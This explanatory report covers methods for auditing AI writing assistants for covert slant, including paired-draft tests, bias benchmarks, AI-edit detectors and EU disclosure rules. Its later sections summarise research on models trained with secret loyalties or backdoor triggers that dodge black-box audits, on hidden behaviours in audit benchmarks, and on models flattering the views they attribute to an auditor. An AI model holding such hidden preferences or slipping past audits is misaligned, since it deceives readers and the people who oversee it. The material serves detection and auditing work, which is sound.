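1. **Write matched drafts.** Each pair contains the same claims, figures, hedges and limitations, in the same order. One draft makes the case for Alder and the other makes it for Brook. The council writes 20 pairs, covering matters such as cost, noise and repairs.
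2. **Send both drafts with the same request.** Each goes into a new session with no saved notes, worded as an ordinary editing job.
3. **Repeat.** Outputs vary, so the council sends each draft five times and averages the results. The repeats make each pair's result steadier, but they don't turn 20 pairs into 100.
4. **Score the revisions blind.** Raters who don't know the hypothesis compare each revision with its draft. They see "the company" in place of the name, and score the change from −2 (a much weaker case for the company) to +2 (a much stronger one).
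5. **Count the direction.** For each pair, the council subtracts Brook's average score from Alder's. A positive result favours Alder, a negative one favours Brook, and zero is a tie.

| Pair | Change to Alder draft | Change to Brook draft | Difference | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 | Alder |
| Noise | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 | Alder |
| Repairs | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | Neither |
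| Safety | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 | Brook |

The subtraction removes habits that affect both drafts equally. In the noise pair, the assistant weakened both cases, as a cautious model might, but it weakened Brook's more. In the repairs pair, it exaggerated both cases equally, which is a fault but doesn't favour either side.

### A sign test

Suppose that none of the 20 pairs is a tie and 15 favour Alder. If the assistant treated the companies alike, each pair would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses can fall in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely ways. The number of ways to get at least 15 heads is

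15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700

which gives a probability of about 0.021. The council would have been just as interested in 15 results for Brook, so it doubles this figure to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.04. An even-handed assistant would therefore produce a result at least this lopsided about 4% of the time. By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a slant. Fourteen pairs out of 20 would give 0.12, which does not.

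The p-value is not the probability that the assistant is even-handed, and it does not explain why the assistant favours Alder. The sign test also does not account for the size of each shift, so a reversed conclusion counts the same as a slightly stronger verb.

A test with 20 pairs can easily miss a real slant. If an assistant would favour Alder in 75% of all possible pairs, the test would find at least 15 pairs favouring Alder only about 62% of the time. If the assistant would favour Alder in 60% of all possible pairs, the council would need around 200 pairs for an 80% chance of finding the slant.

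### Testing many topics

An employer might run the same test on 20 topics, with 20 pairs for each. Even if the assistant had no slant on any of them, the probability of a 15–5 split or worse on at least one topic would be 1 − (1 − 0.041)²⁰, or about 57%. In that case, an employer who reported only that topic would be accusing the supplier because of a chance result.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 topics, the threshold becomes 0.05/20, or 0.0025. A topic then needs 18 of 20 pairs to pass, because 17 gives a p-value of 0.0026. This prevents most false findings but makes real slants harder to detect.

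The employer could instead treat the first round as a search and retest any suspicious topic with new drafts. A topic that reached 15 by luck has about a 2% chance of doing so again in the same direction. The employer should decide on the topics, the number of pairs and the scoring before seeing any results, because changing the rules afterwards makes it easy to find a pattern.

### What published tests have found

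Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the best-known paired test of language models. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. In a typical pair, one request is to argue for a Democratic health policy and the other is to argue for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similarly helpful. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

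Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness, but GPT-5's judgements matched Claude's on 92% of a sample of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

The published score doesn't show which side a model favours. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* uses a grader to judge whether the first answer is better, the second is better or the two are similar, and the score is the percentage of pairs judged similar. A score of 95% leaves about 67 uneven pairs. If those split 34 to 33, the model has no overall lean, but if 60 of them favour the same party, it clearly does. Anthropic released its requests and grading instructions, so an outside auditor could count how many pairs favour each side.

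Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, ran newer models on Anthropic's requests and on a test of their own. Theirs has 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, and a judge looks for differences in rhetoric, such as caveats attached to only one side. Higher scores mean more equal treatment:

| Model | Equal help (Anthropic's requests) | Similar rhetoric (Phan and colleagues' test) |
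|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

A model can therefore help both sides about equally and still write about them differently. The rhetoric scores should be read with some caution, because the judge had a list of 38 manipulation techniques to look for, and answers about two different subjects will always differ somewhat. The scores also measure only how far a pair of answers diverges, not which side benefits.

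*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses main pairs of scenarios, which describe legally equivalent conflicts with different countries in each role, and control pairs, which measure how much a model's answers ordinarily vary. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps between main and control pairs. Much of the gap arose because they rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other, in 22.3% and 14.2% of the main pairs. An auditor testing an editor should likewise record refusals separately, because when the editor refuses to edit a draft, there is no change in meaning to score.

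### Has anyone tested editing?

These tests measured responses to questions and to requests for new text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested editing. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on a balanced mix of left-wing and right-wing political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, sometimes from the writer's rating or notes and sometimes by improving or rewriting the full paragraph. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the texts and their writers on 29 attributes.

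Overall, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Across the 20 attributes with such a scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. Editing therefore changed readers' impressions less than writing from scratch, but the effect was still clear. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction for all 29 attributes. Because they compared each writer's own text with the AI version, rather than two mirrored drafts, the finding about extremity doesn't show whether the left or the right gained.

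Two studies of feedback on student writing come closer to a paired test of revision advice. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) used 600 essays and swapped male and female words in the text or changed the author's stated gender in the request. It then compared the resulting differences in feedback with the normal variation in the model's output. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) also used 600 essays but varied only the description of the student. An auditor could similarly change only the company's name in a draft and compare what the assistant advises the author to cut.

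None of these studies asked an assistant to edit mirrored drafts and then counted which side gained. The largest test of text transformed by assistants shows why the drafts need to match. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, had three web browsers summarise 13,777 news articles. Microsoft's Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Perplexity's Comet showed no such difference.

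All three browsers summarised the same articles, so the articles alone can't explain Edge's result. But all three toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them, and the researchers think this may reflect how the original articles expressed those views. That explanation is hard to rule out because real articles differ in many ways at once.

### Favouritism or exaggeration?

Even a very lopsided count can have more than one explanation. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared politicians' biographies in Wikipedia with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. A program estimated how conservative each biography's author seemed. It rated Grokipedia's version further right for 89% of 572 Republicans and 53% of 590 Democrats, or about 71% overall. A sign test on those 1,162 pairs of biographies would leave almost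 no doubt about a shift to the right.

Koch and Posztos concluded that Grokipedia mostly exaggerates a pattern already present in Wikipedia. In both, the more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, but this relationship was about twice as steep in Grokipedia. Biographies of the most liberal politicians were further left in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

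They also checked whether Grokipedia favoured politicians backed by xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Republicans in 27 races where Musk's campaign group had spent heavily moved right by 0.172 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. The difference could easily be chance, although a small extra favour might not show up in a sample of this size. This check is more useful than the overall count for detecting covert manipulation because it tests whether the slant serves a particular person's interest. However, the program couldn't distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's views.

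### What to compare with

The mirrored draft is the first comparison to make, but it isn't always enough. If Brook's surfaces have failed elsewhere, an assistant with that information may be justified in treating the company's claims more cautiously. Invented companies would avoid this problem, but they would not trigger a secret preference for the real Alder.

Another vendor's assistant is a cheap and quick baseline, but it may lean the same way. Models from different companies push essays in a common direction, and Röttger and colleagues never found two models shifting readers' impressions significantly in opposite directions. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) reports that when four models answered questions about right-leaning news articles, 60–66% of the errors that a classifier could label as left- or right-leaning were left-leaning. An auditor who compared any two of these models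 would find little difference and might wrongly conclude that neither had a slant.

Human edits of the same drafts are a better baseline. The council could ask several editors with varied views to make the same edits to the 20 pairs, and have the same raters score the results. For each pair, it could then subtract the difference between the human edits' scores from the difference between the assistant's, and run the sign test on the resulting values. If people who know the industry also treat Brook's claims more cautiously, much of the apparent slant will disappear.

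Human edits vary too, so comparing the assistant with human editors takes more pairs than comparing it with a fair coin. If the assistant favoured Alder in 15 of 20 pairs and a separate group of editors favoured it in 10 of 20, a standard test of the two counts would give a p-value of about 0.19. The assistant's result would be unusual for a fair coin but not clearly different from the editors' result.

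Other AI baselines can help locate the cause of a slant. If the underlying model treats both companies alike when run without the product's standing instructions, those instructions are the likely source. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) used a similar design with 123 students in three groups, who wrote with no AI, with a neutral assistant, or with an assistant instructed to show gender bias. Comparing the three groups can separate the effect of the biased instructions from the effect of using an assistant at all.

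The auditor's identity can also affect the result. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models' answers shifted noticeably to the right when the models were told a conservative Republican was asking, but barely shifted left for a progressive. The models that leaned furthest left by default shifted right the most, which suggests that part of their apparent slant came from matching the presumed views of the person asking. An employer should therefore test with its writers' normal accounts and requests.

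### Rare slants

The main limit of a paired test is that it can't find a slant on a topic nobody tests. If an assistant is slanted on one topic in a hundred, a test of 100 randomly chosen topics has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 topics.

A test that includes the right topic can still miss the slant. With only one pair per topic, a single odd result wouldn't stand out from the others. With 20 pairs for each of 300 topics, the council would have to score 6,000 pairs, and after a Bonferroni correction, 19 of the 20 pairs on a topic would have to lean the same way to count as evidence of a slant. A slant that affected 75% of pairs would meet that threshold only about 2% of the time.

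Auditors will usually do better with a short list of suspects. They can ask who had the access to slant the assistant and what that person or company would gain, then write many pairs about the products, people or policies involved. This won't catch a slant that serves an interest nobody has thought of.

Almost no test of this kind will detect a slant tied to a secret phrase. Unless a draft contains the phrase, the assistant treats both sides normally, so adding more pairs doesn't help. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Standard outside tests found none of these loyalties when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured.

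### Inspecting the model's weights

Someone with a copy of the model can examine its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested this on small models with a hidden trigger phrase. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model it was trained from, and measures how strongly the changes respond to each word or part of a word. Ordinary training also produces strong responses, so the method looks for ones that are unusual compared with those of several clean models trained from the same original.

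In all 14 ordinary cases, the top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 items was part of the real trigger phrase. Khilar found these candidates without running the suspect model or knowing in advance that it had a trigger. An auditor could then put a candidate into one set of paired drafts, leave it out of the other and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes.

The result is far from a check on commercial assistants. The models had at most half a billion parameters and all learned the same artificial task, and Khilar showed that someone who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the hidden behaviour. The search also covered only trigger phrases, so the study doesn't show whether the method would find a general preference for one company.

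Access to a model's internals doesn't always help, either. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator look for those behaviours. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary chat and in 58% with its best tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts. Tools that read the models' internals helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that such tools helped auditors find a planted racial bias, but one of them made an age bias harder to find.

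The company that trained a model can inspect it in this way, and so can anyone who downloads an open model, provided they have the original version and some clean models for comparison. A publisher that uses a commercial assistant through a website usually has none of these. Even inspecting the full weights wouldn't reveal a slant in a product's standing instructions, which are separate from the model.

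## What can a reader tell from the finished text?

People often confuse whether AI edited a text with whether the edits are misleading. A reader who suspects a report may run it through an AI detector, which can at best show that AI edited it. The report may still be accurate even if an assistant polished every sentence, and a person can write a misleading report without AI.

### Does AI editing have a recognisable style?

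Many AI detectors look for text that a model wrote from scratch. Text that a model has edited is harder to detect, because it may keep most of the author's words.

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested whether AI editing leaves the same traces as AI writing from scratch. They took 1,000 human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts and Reddit. Three open models edited each text in response to 31 requests, from correcting grammar to adding detail, each at three target levels of change. The researchers analysed 273,420 of the edited texts using 14 features of style, such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary.

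Text that models wrote from scratch was consistent, and its vocabulary was more varied and more evenly used than that of human writing. A simple classifier using only the 14 features distinguished it from human text with 92% accuracy.

Edited text had a different profile. On average, editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and word use slightly less even, though one model made word use more even. The biggest change was a fall in the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. A reader therefore can't rely on one list of telltale signs for both text written by a model and text edited by one.

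Edited text can still be detected. In random pairs of one edited and one human text, a classifier using the 14 features picked out the edited one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. EditLens, a neural network trained to recognise AI editing, did so 97% of the time. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts, EditLens caught 91% of the edited ones.

The test probably suited EditLens, because the editing requests came from the same research that produced EditLens and aimed to change 30%, 50% or 70% of the text. The more a model had changed, the easier the text was to recognise. A report in which an assistant had changed one verb would be much harder to recognise.

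### Estimating edits word by word

A score for a whole text doesn't show where the edits are. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, describe a program that estimates which words AI has edited and how heavily. To train it, they aligned edited texts with their originals and labelled each word in the edited version:

- A word kept from the original counts as unedited.
- A replacement counts as edited. Its intensity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the new word is less similar in meaning to the old one.
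- An inserted word counts as edited, with an intensity of 1.

After training, MixDetect needs only the finished text. For each word *i*, it estimates the probability that AI edited it (*q*) and the intensity of the edit if so (*μ*). For a text of *n* words, the overall score is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *qᵢμᵢ* = *Q* × *M*

*Q* is the estimated share of words that AI edited, and *M* is the average intensity of those edits. A text with 60% of its words lightly edited (*M* = 0.2) and one with 15% heavily edited (*M* = 0.8) would both have a combined score (*Q* × *M*) of 0.12, but the separate figures show the difference.

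MixDetect gives a randomly chosen edited word a higher probability than a randomly chosen unedited one 88.5% of the time. It also distinguishes AI editing from ordinary revision. On 86 student essays, the average score was about 0.011 for both the originals and the versions revised by people, but 0.594 for the versions edited by AI.

The labels don't mark deleted words, because those words are not in the finished text. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for misleading changes. If an assistant cuts "although the count covers only three months" from the cycle-lane report, every remaining word may be the officer's own.

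The intensity score also measures how much the wording changed, not how much a reader's conclusion would change. Replacing "may" with "will" changes one word, so it would hardly move the score of a long report. When Bao and colleagues tested the request "Fix any mistakes", the scores rose only slightly. They say nobody should use MixDetect as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision, such as a finding of academic misconduct.

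### Can people tell without a detector?

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested 214 people who used LinkedIn at least monthly. They took six real posts from before 2020, so no chatbot had written or edited them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b, a small open model, each altered every post in response to four prompts.

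Each participant read four unlabelled posts, one original and three altered. They rated how trustworthy and transparent each post seemed, then judged whether a human had written it without AI.

Of the 856 judgements, 49.1% were right, 37.7% were wrong and 13.2% were "don't know". Excluding the "don't know" answers, 56.5% were right. Participants tended to assume that a human had written the post, so they judged 67% of the originals correctly but only 43% of the altered posts. Someone who called every post AI-altered would have been right 75% of the time.

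Readers rated altered posts about as trustworthy as the originals, with a difference of less than 0.02 points on a five-point scale. One prompt asked the model to add an idea that the post did not contain, and readers rated those posts about 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts the models had simply refined. Only Claude's versions with an added idea scored clearly higher than the human originals on both trust and transparency.

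The study used only six original posts, so it can't show how people would judge reports or research papers. But it gives no reason to expect readers to distrust a claim because a model invented it. The study's readers had no way to see where the idea came from.

### False accusations

A detector can also flag people who wrote every word themselves. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, before and after native speakers professionally edited them. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers.

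About 105,000 of the pairs dated from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as the period before ChatGPT, so any AI flag on these documents was almost certainly false. False-positive rates on the unedited versions ranged from 0% for a detector called Binoculars to 100% for one that measures how predictable each word is.

Human editing also changed the verdicts, in different directions:

| Detector | Flagged before human editing | Flagged after human editing |
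|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A scientist who pays a human editor could therefore look more or less like a chatbot, depending on which detector a journal uses.

Some of the rates near 100% may reflect a badly placed cut-off, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a common scale and used the same cut-off for all of them. They tested no commercial detectors. They included no AI-written texts, so a detector with a rate near zero might be accurate or might just flag very little. The study also had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native writers fare worse, though earlier research has found that they do.

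### Why a perfect detector would not be enough

Suppose AI has edited 600 of 1,000 reports, and 10 of those 600 contain a covert manipulation. A perfect detector of AI editing flags all 600. A randomly chosen report has a 1% chance of containing a manipulation, and a flagged report has a 1.7% chance. If AI had edited all 1,000, a flag would not change the chance at all.

A perfect detector also wouldn't identify the edits that matter, since many AI edits are corrected spellings and some make a claim more accurate.

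A clean result would not rule out an assistant's influence either, because an author who follows revision advice leaves no AI wording to detect.

### Checking the claims themselves

A reader can look for misleading claims without knowing who or what wrote them. Each check below compares the text with something else the reader can obtain.

**A reader can check a cited claim against its source.** If the published report still says that the lane's cost was "in line with similar schemes (Harlow, 2023)", a reader can open Harlow's study as easily as the officer could and check whether it supports the claim as strongly as the report states it. Readers can't check claims based on the council's own survey this way unless the council publishes the data.

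**A reader can check each main claim in the summary against the results**, looking at the number of people, the comparison, the time period and any hedge. An author may ask an assistant to polish only the abstract or executive summary, which leaves the original evidence in the body of the text. In the booking-system report, for example, the summary might praise shorter waits while a full table of results showed that waits had fallen further at the other clinics. A mismatch isn't evidence of AI editing, since authors can overstate their findings without help.

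**A reader can sometimes compare the text with earlier versions.** Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before formal publication, usually keep each numbered version. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds old copies of many web pages. A reader can compare two versions with a diff tool and check whether new evidence justifies any claim that became stronger. The diff won't show whether a person or an assistant made the change. If the assistant worked on the text before it was first published, the reader won't find an earlier version.

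### Statements that no longer fit together

A reader with only one version can still look for contradictions in it. When someone changes a fact, other sentences may depend on the original.

Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, gives the example of a paper about a dataset of 215 documents. The paper calls the dataset "medium-scale" and "neither tiny nor sprawling", and mentions "a few hundred items". If an edit reduces the number to 80, all three descriptions become wrong, although none of them contains the number. A reader who notices "a few hundred items" in a paper about 80 documents has found either a leftover from another version or a mistake.

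EditPropBench measures how well AI editors correct sentences that a change elsewhere in the text has made outdated. Kruthof generated artificial research papers from lists of facts, so the sentences that depended on each fact could be recorded. In each of the 122 test cases, one fact is changed and a model must update the paper. A good revision corrects every dependent sentence and leaves the unrelated ones alone.

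Models updated almost all the sentences that repeated the old number or used a standard label such as "medium-scale". They did much worse on vague descriptions, such as "neither tiny nor sprawling". On 461 of these harder cases, five systems made between 15% and 71% of the necessary corrections. Readers should therefore pay most attention to vague descriptions of size, difficulty or success.

The test papers typically contained four of these harder cases. If the best system corrected each one independently 70.5% of the time, it would correct all four in about 25% of papers (0.705⁴) and leave at least one uncorrected in roughly three out of four.

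Real papers offer fewer opportunities. Kruthof had a model search 199 recent papers on language technology for descriptions that rest on a number, such as "large-scale" or "near-perfect", and it found them in 74 (37%). EditPropBench tested only editors, so it doesn't show how many leftovers a human reader would notice.

The same kind of check works for claims about causes and limits. Suppose the cycle-lane report's summary says the lane improved health, but a later section says the survey couldn't separate the lane's effect from that of its users' habits. These statements conflict, and the reader can ask the council which one it endorses.

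Wording left over from an earlier draft can show that something is wrong, but not that anyone meant to mislead. An author who corrects a miscounted dataset and forgets to change "medium-scale" leaves the same inconsistency as someone who changes the count to deceive readers.

The absence of leftovers is only weak evidence that a text wasn't manipulated. A careful manipulator can make the rest of the text agree with the altered claim, and an honest full rewrite can do the same by accident, because the model generates every sentence after reading the changed version. Some changes never create a conflict, such as deleting a limitation that a report mentions only once. The misleading version of the booking-system report was also consistent throughout.

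### What disclosure rules offer

Since a finished text may contain no clues, a reader might hope for a label. The table sets out what some prominent rules require.

| Rule | What it requires | Who could verify compliance | Would it reveal a changed claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies mark AI-generated or altered text in a form that software can read, with an exception for standard editing | National authorities, and anyone with a detection tool if the mark survives | No, it shows only that AI was involved |
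| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations label AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility | National authorities with records of the review | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No one may supply or use AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm | National authorities with access to the system | Not to readers, though an investigation might |
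| English Wikipedia | Editors may use AI for basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the results | Other editors, in part | Only if the page history contains the earlier wording |
| Springer Nature | Authors need not declare AI copy editing | Not applicable | No |
| Elsevier | Authors declare AI use beyond basic language checks | Journal editors, by asking for drafts | No |

### The EU's marking duty

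The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed some of the Act's deadlines. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, the transparency duties in Article 50 still applied from 2 August, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output. The marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

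The law exempts systems from marking if they assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), correcting grammar and lightly polishing style need no mark, provided that the substance, meaning, style and message stay the same. Rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning needs a mark. If one assistant does both, the company must mark only the substantial changes.

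Under that reading, the officer's grammar check should have carried a mark, because it turned a statement about a pattern into a claim about a cause. But the company's software would first have to detect that the grammar check had changed the meaning, which authors and checkers also struggle to do. A company could avoid this problem by marking everything its assistant writes or edits, but the mark would then appear on both accurate and misleading texts.

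The guidelines also leave out very short outputs, including single words. An assistant that suggests replacing "may" with "will" might therefore fall outside the duty, even though the swap changes the claim. Translations are exempt too. According to Covington, a law firm, the draft guidelines published in May had treated them as substantive changes that needed a mark.

Even when a text is properly marked, the mark shows only that AI generated or altered the content, without identifying the altered claim. Companies don't have to record what their systems changed. Readers may not see the mark, because it only has to be machine-readable. Companies must provide a way to detect it, but readers have to choose to use it.

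The Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July 2026 and said they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. Even then they won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities enforce the duty itself. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

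Article 50(4) comes closer to what readers want because it requires a visible disclosure on some published text. A council report on a cycle lane would probably count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. But the council doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and the council takes editorial responsibility for it. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, written about the draft guidelines, says the reviewer must have relevant expertise and examine the content, so a spelling check isn't enough.

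That exemption could help readers more than a label would, because it gives the council a reason to have an expert check the claims. Readers would still have to trust that the review took place and that the reviewer noticed the change.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Digital Omnibus added bans on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse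 material.

Most of the misleading changes in the catalogue would probably not meet this standard. An assistant that secretly strengthened claims about a road surface might waste public money, but a regulator would have to show significant harm to a person or group. The case would be stronger against an assistant that removed warnings from medical leaflets to help a drug company.

The ban may discourage companies from building such assistants, but a reader can't tell from the text whether a company has broken it.

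### Wikipedia and scientific publishers

In March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite articles. One exception lets editors ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing. They must review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own. The rule also warns that a model can go beyond the request and change the text's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it.

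Wikipedia's page histories are more useful to a reader than the rule itself. If an editor uses an assistant on a paragraph that is already online, anyone can compare the old and new wording and check the cited source. But an editor who uses an assistant on a new paragraph will often do so before posting it. The page history then begins with the revised version, so nobody else can see what the assistant changed.

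Scientific publishers rely mainly on authors to disclose AI use. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, doesn't require authors to declare AI copy editing, defined as improving human-written text for readability, style, grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. This can include changes of wording. Authors remain responsible for the final text and must agree that the edits reflect their original work. Elsevier requires authors to declare using AI to prepare a manuscript, but exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. Publishers revise these policies, so a journal's current instructions may differ.

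An author who accepted the cycle-lane edit as a grammar correction could follow either policy in good faith and declare nothing. Even an author who made a full declaration would report only using a named tool to improve the language. To find changed claims, an editor would have to ask for the original draft, and few readers could do that.

Authors could publish their draft from before the assistant's edits alongside the final text. Readers could then compare the two, but they would still have to decide which changes mattered and trust that the author had supplied the real draft.
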